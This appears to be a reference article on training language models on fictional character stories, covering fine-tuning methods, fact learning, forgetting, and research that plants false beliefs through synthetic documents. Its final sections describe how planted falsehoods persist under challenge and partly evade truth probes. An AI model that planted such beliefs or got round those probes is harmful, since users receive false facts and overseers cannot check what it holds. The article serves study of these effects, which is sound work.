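# Training language models on stories about fictional characters: what they take as fact and what happens to their general knowledge

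## What it means to train a model on a character's story

A large language model is a program that takes some text and produces a likely continuation. Developers of games, companion apps and interactive fiction often want a model to speak as a particular fictional character. They can describe the character in the instructions that go with each conversation. They can also train the model further on writing about the character, so that the character becomes part of the model itself. This writing, or character material, includes profiles, scenes, dialogue and narrative summaries. A narrative summary is a short prose account of a story's events and people in plain declarative sentences.

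This kind of training changes the model in every conversation, including those where nobody asked for the character. A developer therefore has to watch both character fidelity (how closely the model's answers match the character's voice, knowledge and views) and general reliability (how accurately it answers and how well it performs on tasks unrelated to the character).

Here is the summary of a very small story, invented for this reference:

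> Marta Velin keeps the Skarv lighthouse. The capital of Norway is Bergen, which lies on the country's west coast. Marta thinks that sea air causes scurvy.

Marta and her lighthouse are fictional. The story's statements about Norway's capital and the cause of scurvy are false, since the capital is Oslo and scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. Its statement that Bergen lies on the west coast is true, but the wording doesn't distinguish it from the others.

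### Why developers go beyond a prompt

The easiest way to make a model respond as Marta is to put her description in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the model stops responding as her once the description is deleted.

A prompt can describe a character to a model, but it has to hold everything the character should know, and it takes up room in every conversation. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), a paper on prompts for game characters, reports that adding details of role, persona and scene improves consistency but lengthens the prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses "persona drift" to describe a prompted model's behaviour gradually diverging from its assigned role. One proposed cause is that the opening instructions have less influence as the conversation gets longer. Even the first reply can be too generic. According to *Improving General Role-Playing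 Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a model without role-specific training treats the profile as ordinary context and uses safe, generic phrases in place of the details that make the character recognisable.

Training on a character's story can also aim to teach the model about the story's world. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on a character's reconstructed experiences because they thought plain instructions lacked the detail to describe a living person. In its *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou lists simpler prompts, steadier output and built-in world knowledge among its aims for a small model that plays game characters.

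Zhan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time-Matching*, agree that prompts alone often fall short, especially for well-known figures, but they avoid training because of the data and computing power it takes. Shao and colleagues were writing about the models of 2023. Stronger models are better at staying in a prompted role, so the case for training on a character is probably now strongest for small, cheap ones.

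### From raw text to a speaking character

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of a base model that, given a question about the capital of France, might add more questions about capitals instead of answering.

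Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. The developer supplies example prompts with good answers, in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but usually only the answer counts towards the score. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token answer. If everything were scored, about 95 per cent of the terms would come from text that the user supplies anyway. The prompt still shapes the answer, because the model uses it to predict each answer token. Developers also take smaller steps in SFT than in pretraining, ten to a hundred times smaller according to the RLHF Book.

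Continued training changes an already trained model's weights by training it further on new text. On raw text, it works the same way as pretraining, and *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) also calls this "continual pretraining" or "unsupervised fine-tuning". If a developer trains on Marta's summary this way, the model is trained to predict every token, from "Marta" to "scurvy". The text contains no question or answer, and the model gets no practice speaking as her.

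SFT on dialogue provides that practice. A training example might pair a visitor's question about the lighthouse with a reply in Marta's voice. Shao and colleagues built such examples from profiles, mostly Wikipedia pages. They had one language model propose scenes from the person's life and expand them into scripts with speech and private thoughts, then trained another model on the scripts. The method produced about 1,600 scenes and 750,000 words per character. Most of this text has to be invented, even for a real person such as Beethoven, because a profile does not record everyday conversations.

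Developers often combine the stages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that continued pretraining made its model for Indian languages fluent in the target languages and domains, while SFT taught it to follow requests and hold a conversation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses the same order, training a base model first on a small collection of articles mixed with general web text and then on ordinary conversations. A developer who trains a finished chat model on raw summaries reverses this order, and no later training reinforces the chat behaviour.

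### What the loss measures

Each of these stages lowers a single number, the loss:

$$L = -\sum \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

The sum includes only the tokens that count toward the loss. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the same expression, averaged over the training documents. A token adds nothing if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower its probability. Suppose the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.001 after "The capital of Norway is". That adds 6.9 to the loss, using natural logarithms and treating the name as a single token. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the contribution drops to 0.7. Because probabilities sum to one, the probabilities of other tokens must fall by the same total amount, and "Oslo", which held most of the probability, can lose the most.

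The formula treats "Skarv" and "west" the same way because it has no term for whether a sentence is true. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in pretraining text carry no true-or-false labels. In the paper behind that article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that large collections of text contain many factual errors and that base models may reproduce them. They add that later training should stop a model from confidently stating falsehoods, except where that is appropriate, as when a user asks for fiction. Marta's developer constantly needs that exception for fiction, but also needs the model not to state falsehoods confidently elsewhere.

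A model can have a low loss on the summary without treating the story as fact elsewhere. The probability in the formula depends on the earlier tokens, which in the summary include a sentence about Marta and her lighthouse. One model might complete "The capital of Norway is" with "Bergen" wherever the words occur, while another does so only after a mention of Marta. If their other predictions are identical, the two models have exactly the same loss on this summary, so the developer cannot tell from the loss which one the training has produced. That depends on how the change carries over to text outside the summary and on what else was in the training mix.

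### Changing all the weights or adding a few

The weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can alter every entry. Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, which freezes an original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in the original. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until training changes B.

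The small trained set of weights is called a LoRA adapter. Developers can add it to W₀ for use and subtract it later to recover the original weights. This suits developers with many characters. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues calculated that one model with a hundred adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that a single server can also keep many adapters loaded at once. However, LoRA learns less efficiently than full fine-tuning when the training set exceeds the adapter's capacity.

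An adapter can change a model's answers on any subject, even though the original weights stay frozen. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ contains the frozen weights and BA is the adapter's update. While the adapter is on, BAx is added whether the question is about income tax or the lighthouse. Switching the adapter off removes all its effects, including the Marta character. A developer who can load the adapter only when a user asks for Marta has a much easier problem than one whose single model must play Marta and act as a general assistant at the same time.

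### What a well-trained model should answer

A chat model responds as a default helpful persona, the assistant, unless someone asks it to play a character. The right answer to a question often depends on whether the user is addressing the character Marta or the assistant.

| In the summary | Kind of claim | In character, as Marta | Out of character, as the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta keeps the Skarv lighthouse | Invented-entity claim: concerns a person or thing that does not exist | She keeps the light at Skarv | Marta is fictional, and so is the lighthouse |
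| Norway's capital is Bergen | Real-world falsehood: concerns a real person, place or thing and is false outside the story | Bergen | Oslo, though Bergen in Marta's story |
| Sea air causes scurvy, Marta thinks | Character belief: something the character holds true, whether or not the story or the world agrees | Sea air causes it | Lack of vitamin C causes it; Marta blames sea air |
| Bergen lies on the west coast | True background | On the west coast | On the west coast |

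An assistant that answers "Bergen" while playing Marta is not lying. The constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions, which present a claim as true, from performative ones, which both speakers know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Role-play is performative. The constitution also allows answers within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without addressing whether tarot works. By the same reasoning, the assistant can say who keeps the Skarv lighthouse when the user is plainly discussing the story. The assistant should answer "Oslo" when a user types only "What is the capital of Norway?", because nothing in that question sets up a fictional framework.

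The summary attributes to Marta the idea that sea air causes scurvy, but never states that it does, even in her world. An assistant that presents this as a fact of the story has misread the text. The true statement that Bergen is on the west coast guards against the opposite mistake, because a model that had learned to reject everything that appeared alongside Marta would get Bergen's location wrong.

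Portraying a character faithfully can also require ignorance of things the character wouldn't know. Shao and colleagues use the term "character hallucination" for a character who knows too much, such as an ancient Roman who can write Python code. They trained their models on scenes in which the character is bewildered by such questions, whereas the assistant should write the code when asked.

### Four ways the training can fail

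No published study appears to train a model on plot summaries of one character and then measure everything that can go wrong. Most of the evidence comes from related experiments, which usually test for one kind of failure each. A good result on one kind doesn't show that a model will avoid the others.

A model trained on a character's story may state fiction as fact. When it isn't playing the character, it might recommend the fictional Skarv lighthouse to a tourist or say that Bergen is Norway's capital, because the story presents these things as true.

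A model trained on a character's story may take on the character's views. For example, if a character named Marta believes that sea air causes scurvy, the model may later give that as the cause when a worried parent asks about the disease. It has learned the claim as a fact, without the context that Marta believes it. The model can pick up opinions and values in the same way, and these are harder to detect because they can't be checked against a reference book.

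The character's traits may spread to the assistant. For example, if fuller character material shows Marta as curt and suspicious of strangers, the assistant could become curt and suspicious in a conversation about spreadsheets, even if every fact it gives is still correct. This can happen because the assistant is itself a persona produced by training, and a loosely defined one. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) call it "under-specified" in *Open Character Training*, where they set out to give the assistant a new character, such as a sarcastic or loving one. Marta's developer wants the assistant to stay the same, so such a change would count as damage here. The default persona can also shift without this training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes models drifting away from it during some conversations.

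The last failure is forgetting, in which further training lowers a model's performance on things it could do or knew before. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since at least 1989, usually under the name "catastrophic forgetting" (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026). The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) identifies it as the main risk of continued pretraining. A model might get worse at things unrelated to lighthouses or Norway, such as arithmetic, following instructions or a language the story never uses. The most common defence is replay, which mixes general text like that used in earlier training into the new training data.

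One wrong answer can belong under two of these headings. A model that names Bergen as Norway's capital has asserted a fiction and has also stopped giving the correct answer. Follow-up questions help to separate the two effects. If the model still places the Norwegian parliament and the royal palace in Oslo, most of its knowledge about the city is intact, and the story's claim has been added to it. If those answers are gone too, training has damaged more than the one fact that the summary contradicts.

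## How facts in a story summary get into the model's weights

The lighthouse summary opens with "Marta Velin keeps the Skarv lighthouse." Each training pass makes "Skarv" a more probable continuation of "Marta Velin keeps the", and after enough passes the model can complete the sentence when given its first few words. Users usually ask questions instead, such as "Where does Marta Velin work?", and a model that can recite the whole summary may still answer incorrectly.

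Researchers therefore test for several kinds of learning. Verbatim memorisation means the model can reproduce a stretch of training text exactly. Generalisation to paraphrase means it can supply the same fact when the wording changes, for instance by completing "Marta Velin looks after the light at" with "Skarv". In a harder test, the model must combine facts from several sentences. To complete "The keeper of the Skarv lighthouse blames scurvy on" with "sea air", it must combine a sentence in the summary that links the lighthouse to Marta with another that links Marta to sea air.

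### How a fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed all three kinds of learning step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its partly trained versions and its training data. They wrote 120 passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars led by Zorgon, and added them to OLMo's ordinary pretraining data. Some passages appeared ten times with identical wording, 100 steps apart, some appeared ten times with new wording each time, and some appeared only once. After every step, the team measured the model's probability for the words that completed each test sentence.

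The probability jumped soon after each exposure, then partly sank again while the model trained on other text, so a fact got into the weights through a series of these jumps. All three kinds of learning began at the first exposure. Reciting facts improved the most and combining them the least, although the gains in combining facts usually faded more slowly.

Each time the number of later training steps doubled, the model lost about the same fraction of its original gain. Identical copies produced larger initial gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two were roughly level. Chang and colleagues infer that gains from a fact that appears too rarely never accumulate, because the model loses each one before the next exposure. When they cut the batch size (the amount of text processed per step) from 2,048 sequences to 128, the initial gains were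 larger but faded faster, especially for combined facts.

A developer who trains a model on Marta's summary would see the jumps, but would see little of the fading unless they went on to train it on general conversations. The experiment also differs considerably from Marta's case because it measured small shifts in probability during pretraining and did not test the model with questions.

### Memorising a text without being able to answer questions about it

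In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them the question format, and tested them on questions about the other half.

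The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted its first token more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet in the standard test they correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half. Larger models and as many as 1,350 passes over the text did not fix this.

One clue was that the models did much better on birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, than on anything else, at 33 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. Just after the name, a classifier could identify the employer no better than by guessing. It succeeded only at the words directly before the employer. The model had tied the employer to all the text in front of it, roughly "the person with this birthday, from this city, who studied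 this subject at this university", so a question that gave only the name did not bring up the employer.

Training on five versions of each biography, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, raised accuracy from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, and the classifiers could then identify nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared. Rewording alone raised accuracy to only 41 per cent, while shuffling the original sentences five ways raised it to 70 per cent, so varying the order helped at least as much as varying the wording. Repeating the person's full name in place of "he" or "she" also helped.

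These results suggest that a single copy of Marta's summary may not teach a model to connect "sea air" firmly to Marta. The words always follow the same sentences about a lighthouse and Bergen, so the model can learn to predict them from those sentences instead.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that it matters when the model sees the questions. When they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with only one version of each biography. They compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers first and then uses the textbook to fill in the answers.

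Their models had never processed any ordinary text, which makes the failure look worse than it would be for most developers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, repeated the exercise with 1,000 invented people and two models that had already been through normal pretraining. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Model and training text | After training on biographies | After further training on questions and answers |
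|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B, one version | 7.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B, three versions | 24.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, one version | 52.0 | 89.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, three versions | 54.3 | 94.2 |

The larger model answered half the questions after training on a single version of each biography. The smaller model's score rose from 7.1 to 52.8 per cent after practice with questions about other people, so it had stored far more than it could produce at first. Ordinary pretraining probably helps because it describes many people in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen a small version of this effect when rewriting some people's biographies improved the answers about others.

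Zhu and colleagues also found that even trivial variation helps. They put quotation marks or asterisks around a biography, indented it or scattered extra spaces through it. These changes alone raised the small model's score from 7.1 to 24.3 per cent, about as much as the paraphrases had. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so the gain did not come from longer training.

Changing the spacing does not fix the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to produce A when given B. Marta's name comes before the lighthouse in her summary, so training on that sentence teaches the model to predict "Skarv" from "Marta Velin" but helps much less with predicting "Marta Velin" from "Skarv". The model has to do the latter when a tourist asks "Who keeps the Skarv lighthouse?" The developer can train it to do so by adding a version of the summary that begins "The lighthouse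 at Skarv has a keeper named Marta Velin."

### What models learned from invented events

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built something closer to a story than biographies with six fixed facts. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events on Earth, with made-up people and places, and expand each into a "fictsheet", a structured list of names, places, dates, happenings and reasons. From each fictsheet, GPT-4o wrote 15 documents in styles found on the web: news stories, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents, and 3,036 remained after the team removed duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents.

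The team trained several pretrained models on the documents or on the fictsheets, and kept the questions for testing. Fiction made up 5 per cent of each batch and ordinary web text the rest. When the team tried 50 or 100 per cent fiction, the models memorised the text and never visibly improved on related text they had not trained on. Training a model only on a character's story risks the same result.

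At 5 per cent there was such a period during the first few passes, when the models improved both on the training documents and on other documents about the same events. After that, they kept improving on the training documents but got worse on the others. This decline began before the models could recite everything. Further passes over the same text therefore don't turn recitation into usable knowledge, and a developer who waits until the model can recite the summary has probably trained for too long.

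Models learned the least from the fictsheets. Models trained on them soon reached almost zero loss, but improved less on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on the documents. This is surprising, because a person would find a fact faster in a fictsheet. It is also directly relevant to narrative summaries, which state facts almost as plainly. However, the training set had only 66 fictsheets but roughly a thousand documents, so the models went through the fictsheets many more times. The poor result could come from the terse form, the repetition or both.

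Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training and then asked Llama 3.1 8B about all of them. Accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on the events it had trained on, and almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent, on the events it had never encountered. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from learning particular facts, which complicates every score in the experiment. The researchers think the model had largely picked up general patterns in the fiction, such as what sort of answer tends to be right. Flaws in the questions also contributed. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of them, usually an obviously bad one, and the model often learned to stop choosing it.

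A developer testing whether a model has learned Marta's story should therefore also ask the same kinds of questions about a similar story that was not in the training text. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the model learned the facts in Marta's story. FictionalQA comes close to testing claims about invented entities, such as the Skarv lighthouse. It has no central character, and it deliberately avoids falsehoods about the real world, so it can't show how a model learns the claim about Bergen.

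### One summary or hundreds of versions

If variety makes facts usable, a developer can generate varied text about them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, many of them science fiction stories, totalling about 1.3 million tokens. A language model listed the people, things and ideas in each text. It then took many different combinations of two or three of these and wrote new passages explaining how they were related in that text. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. The team trained Llama 3 8B on these passages, mixed with general web text.

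Training on rewritten versions of the texts raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts from 39.5 per cent to 56.2 per cent. Training on the original texts instead lowered it slightly, to 38.2 per cent. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the quantity of rewritten text doubled, but much more slowly when the rewrites were simple paraphrases.

Rewriting adds no information, so why does it help? Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model of a text as a network of linked things. The original might link A to B and B to C in separate sentences. A language model trained on it learns those two links, but not the one from A to C. In the lighthouse summary, A is the lighthouse, B is Marta and C is sea air. Each round of rewriting picks two things at random, and if a chain of links joins them, it writes that connection down. The share of all pairs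 that the model has learned after t rounds is then roughly

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here p is the share of pairs that the original text links directly, and C sets how much rewriting can add, which depends on how many pairs a chain of links joins. Rewriting reaches some pairs faster than others, and a fraction μ(k) of all pairs has a chance of about a_k of being reached in each round. The curve climbs quickly, then more slowly, and levels off once rewriting has covered the available connections. A short summary has few connections, so its curve should level off sooner than a book's.

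Two other studies compared ways of rewriting. In Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a model first proposed ways of studying each document, such as making a timeline or linking it to related knowledge, and then wrote new text in each of those ways. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used seven fixed instructions for every document, including requests to explain it like a teacher or to work out its implications. All three studies tested models without giving them the source text, and these are their scores in per cent:

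| Study | No further training | Original text | Paraphrases | More varied rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, articles and stories | 39.5 | 38.2 | slow gains | 56.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, obscure facts from Wikipedia | 7.4 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| Tang and colleagues, short Wikipedia passages | 31.3 | – | 86.9 | 91.3 |

The studies disagree about plain paraphrasing. It did far worse than other methods in Lin and colleagues' test, but nearly as well as any other method in Tang and colleagues'. Length may explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues' passages averaged around 150 tokens, and short passages contain few facts for a paraphrase to miss. A 500-word summary is closer in length to those passages than to a 5,000-token story, so paraphrasing might work fairly well for it.

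Using more rewritings raised the score substantially. In Tang and colleagues' setting, the model scored 58.2 per cent with five rewritings of each passage and 70.7 per cent with 27. Reaching 91.3 per cent took 3,200 rewritings of each passage, or about 4,000 times as much text as the original. The untrained model scored almost exactly the same when it was given the passage to read.

A 500-word summary becomes 175,000 words at Yang and colleagues' ratio of 350, about the length of two ordinary novels, and two million words at Tang and colleagues' ratio. A developer could reach 175,000 words more cheaply by repeating the summary 350 times. Training would take the same amount of computing and cover each fact the same number of times, but each fact would always follow exactly the same words.

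Under the FictionalQA training settings, a model would soon see a single summary too many times. Each step used 128 samples, about six of them fiction. If the only fiction were Marta's summary, all six would be identical, and the model would complete five passes over the story before the end of the first step. By step 500 it would have trained on the same text about 3,200 times. With 350 rewritings it would have trained on each one about nine times, and with 640 rewritings, five times. The useful phase in that experiment fell within the first five passes, so hundreds of versions would give the model hundreds of steps to learn before it has completed five passes.

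Rewriting can introduce errors. Yang and colleagues checked 150 of their generated sentences by hand and found that about half were opinions and almost all the rest were accurate. Marta's story is harder to rewrite faithfully because some of it is false. A language model might correct Bergen to Oslo, or drop the words "Marta thinks" and state flatly that sea air causes scurvy. No study here tested for these changes, but developers should check for them, especially since experiments on planting false beliefs have found that consistency between documents matters more than realism.

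### Summary, dialogue or novel

We found no experiment that trains the same model separately on a plot summary, in-character dialogue and the full novel, then compares what it learned from each. Any conclusions must therefore rest on partial comparisons.

Tang and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They trained a separate model on 22 million tokens of each of their seven kinds of rewriting. Explanations of key concepts, the form most like a summary, scored lowest at 79.0 per cent. A discussion between two readers scored 84.3 per cent, a list of implications 85.5 per cent, and all seven kinds together 87.7 per cent. Dialogue can evidently teach facts at least as well as plain exposition, but the speakers here were discussing an encyclopedia passage and were not characters in it.

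In-character dialogue might do better because it resembles the questions that users will ask, and in Lin and colleagues' experiment synthetic questions and answers taught nearly twice as much as paraphrases, 47.9 per cent against 25.7. It might do worse because Marta would say "I keep the light", and Allen-Zhu and Li found that pronouns make facts harder to retrieve by name. Supervised fine-tuning also usually trains the model only on the reply. If a visitor says "You keep the Skarv lighthouse, don't you?" and Marta answers "Aye", the model learns to say "Aye" but learns little about who keeps the lighthouse. A developer who wants dialogue to teach the story's facts should put them in Marta's replies, and some of those replies should include her name and the lighthouse's name. This is an inference from the other experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on a character.

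Training on the full novel would show the model the main facts in varied wording. A novel about Marta would mention the lighthouse in dozens of scenes, each worded differently, whereas a summary mentions it once. Minor facts would still appear only once, often implied rather than stated. Yang and colleagues got poor results from training on original texts, which counts against using the novel unchanged. But they compared 1.3 million tokens of original stories and articles with 455 million tokens of rewritten text, so the difference in quantity could explain much of the result. An attempt to teach a model a novel's world through a LoRA adapter also went poorly.

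A model probably learns a novel's central facts less well from a single summary than from the full text, but better from hundreds of rewritings of that summary. The number of versions seems to matter more than their form. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the best single form beat the weakest by 6.6 points, while increasing the number of rewritings from five to 27 added 12.5 points.

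## Whether the model believes the story, and whether labelling it as fiction helps

A model that answers "Bergen" when asked for Norway's capital may only be repeating a phrase from its training text, or it may have changed how it handles everything that depends on the capital, such as directions to the Norwegian parliament. Here, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, defends it when challenged, reasons from it and represents it internally like a true statement.

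The most detailed tests of this come from researchers who plant false claims in models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did so because controlling what a model takes to be true could be useful in AI safety. They count a firmly planted falsehood as a success, but it would be a failure for Marta's developer, who wants the model to treat "Bergen" as true only within the story.

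### How to plant a false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) worked best. It trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat one claim as true. For each claim, the team started from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim holds, with supporting evidence and consequences. In one such world, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

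A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the mixture to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was already a chat model. The loss covered every token, as in pretraining, except those in a short tag at the start of each synthetic document.

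The team added the tag and the web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on a false account of an ALS drug could mention the drug to someone who had asked about careers in health policy. Marta's developer might similarly find the model repeatedly mentioning a lighthouse in career advice. The two additions made such mentions much rarer and hardly weakened the model's belief in the claim. The mentions had little to do with whether the model took the account as true. When the team asked models what they had recently learned, the planted subject came up about as often whether the question called it true or false.

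A universe context is much like a narrative summary, since both describe in plain statements a world where some false things are true. But SDF goes much further than most developers would with a summary. It uses 20 million tokens, about 30,000 times the length of a 500-word summary, all supporting one claim and its details. The documents also imitate non-fiction and have no central character.

### Testing for belief

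Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a planted claim by giving it tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. The model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

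The team also tested whether a model would keep a false claim when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights protections from the state constitution. The team trained a model on documents in which the amendment passed by 52 per cent to 48. The model still gave that result after the team told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In a debate with a second model, it defended the result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the universe context. A model given the false result only in its prompt gave the real outcome as soon as the team told it to use common sense.

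For the internal test they used truth probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and score a statement as true or false. They applied a standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, to the planted claims. To build a stricter "adversarial" probe, they planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for any single pattern that separated the false from the true, including on subjects the probe had not been trained on.

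### Plausible claims take hold more firmly

The team sorted 24 claims by how plausible a model would find them, then planted them. In the table, the cutoff is the date when the model's original training data ends.

| Kind of claim | Example | In tasks and under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff (5 claims) | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The claims held, but the original model already found many of them plausible | Missed all of them |
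| False event before the cutoff (5) | The Kansas amendment passed | The claims held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The claims held | Caught them |
| Egregious falsehood (9) | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Models used the claims less and often gave them up under scrutiny | Caught them |

Models could still treat egregious claims inconsistently. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when the team asked what was wrong with a passage stating it. A developer who checks for false beliefs only by asking the model to proofread would not discover that it uses the false law elsewhere.

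Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about the planted claims, but it changed its position partway through at most 10 per cent of the time. The claims also carried over from the English documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Belief fell sharply when a simulated web search returned the true account, but a search result with the false account swayed the original model, which had not been trained on the claims, in much the same way. An assistant with access to good sources could therefore give the right answer while still holding the false belief.

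"Norway's capital is Bergen" probably belongs with the egregious claims, since the team classed a similar geographical claim as egregious, that New Zealand has a third main island with a capital called Meridian. Before training, the team also gave the original model a question about each claim, with one true and one false option, and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability predicted how well the model would adopt the claim in training, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a much weaker predictor. Marta's developer could run the two-option test on every real-world falsehood in the summary.

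The false claim about the capital might be one of the safer ones, because a model already has knowledge that contradicts it. It has little that contradicts a story's many smaller inventions about real places, such as a storm that destroyed Bergen's harbour in a particular year, and nothing that contradicts Marta and her lighthouse. Slocum and colleagues did not test fictional characters, but their ordering suggests that claims about invented entities would be among the easiest to plant.

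### Belief or role-play

A model that passes all these tests might still be role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. This objection matters especially when the model is being trained to play a role.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that SDF models are not merely role-playing. They told a model that had not been trained on the false claims to pretend they were true. It answered direct questions just as a model that believed the claims would, but it dropped them when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the SDF models mostly kept them. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model largely gave up the subtle claims and the false events from before the cutoff, and the SDF models did not. According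 to the LessWrong essay, harmful beliefs are only a slightly better test, because models do not reliably refuse to role-play them.

A parent who asks about scurvy gets the same wrong answer whether the model believes it or is playing a role. The difference matters more when a developer tries to fix the model, because an instruction can end a role but not a belief. Other researchers have since applied belief tests to trained personas, where belief and role-play are hardest to tell apart.

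The adversarial probe does not settle whether the model believes the planted claims either. It detected most of the egregious and subtle ones, but it may have done so through quirks of the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise far more often than web text does. The team also found that the probe relied partly on a feature that responds to "what if" scenarios, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Perhaps the model represents some planted claims a little like hypotheticals, which is roughly how one would want it to represent fiction, but it still asserted them.

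### What matters in the documents

To find out what makes SDF work, the team started with a deliberately poor set of documents that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to the claim only vaguely, and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The team then had a language model revise the set, improving one thing at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each raised belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

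The model's belief in the claims stayed about the same whether the team rewrote the finished documents to attribute them to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

A plot summary has the two qualities that matter most here, since it is consistent, being one short text, and it states things directly. It lacks realism and authority, but a developer can't rely on that for protection, because a model can pick up the geography in Marta's story without mistaking the story for a news report.

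Training on plain summaries may make a model somewhat less likely to believe the story. Slocum and colleagues found that expository text that stated the claim without imitating any kind of document instilled belief less well than the same number of tokens of varied documents. In another comparison, with 40,000 texts in each set, paraphrases of the universe context worked as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tasks and estimates that depended on the claim indirectly.

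This complicates the earlier advice to rewrite a summary in many forms. Rewriting everything as guidebooks, letters and interviews helps the model use facts about Marta, such as her job, but it probably also helps the model use the story's false geography, such as the wrong capital for Norway. It would be safer to vary the sentences about Marta and leave the real-world falsehoods out of most versions, although nobody seems to have tried this.

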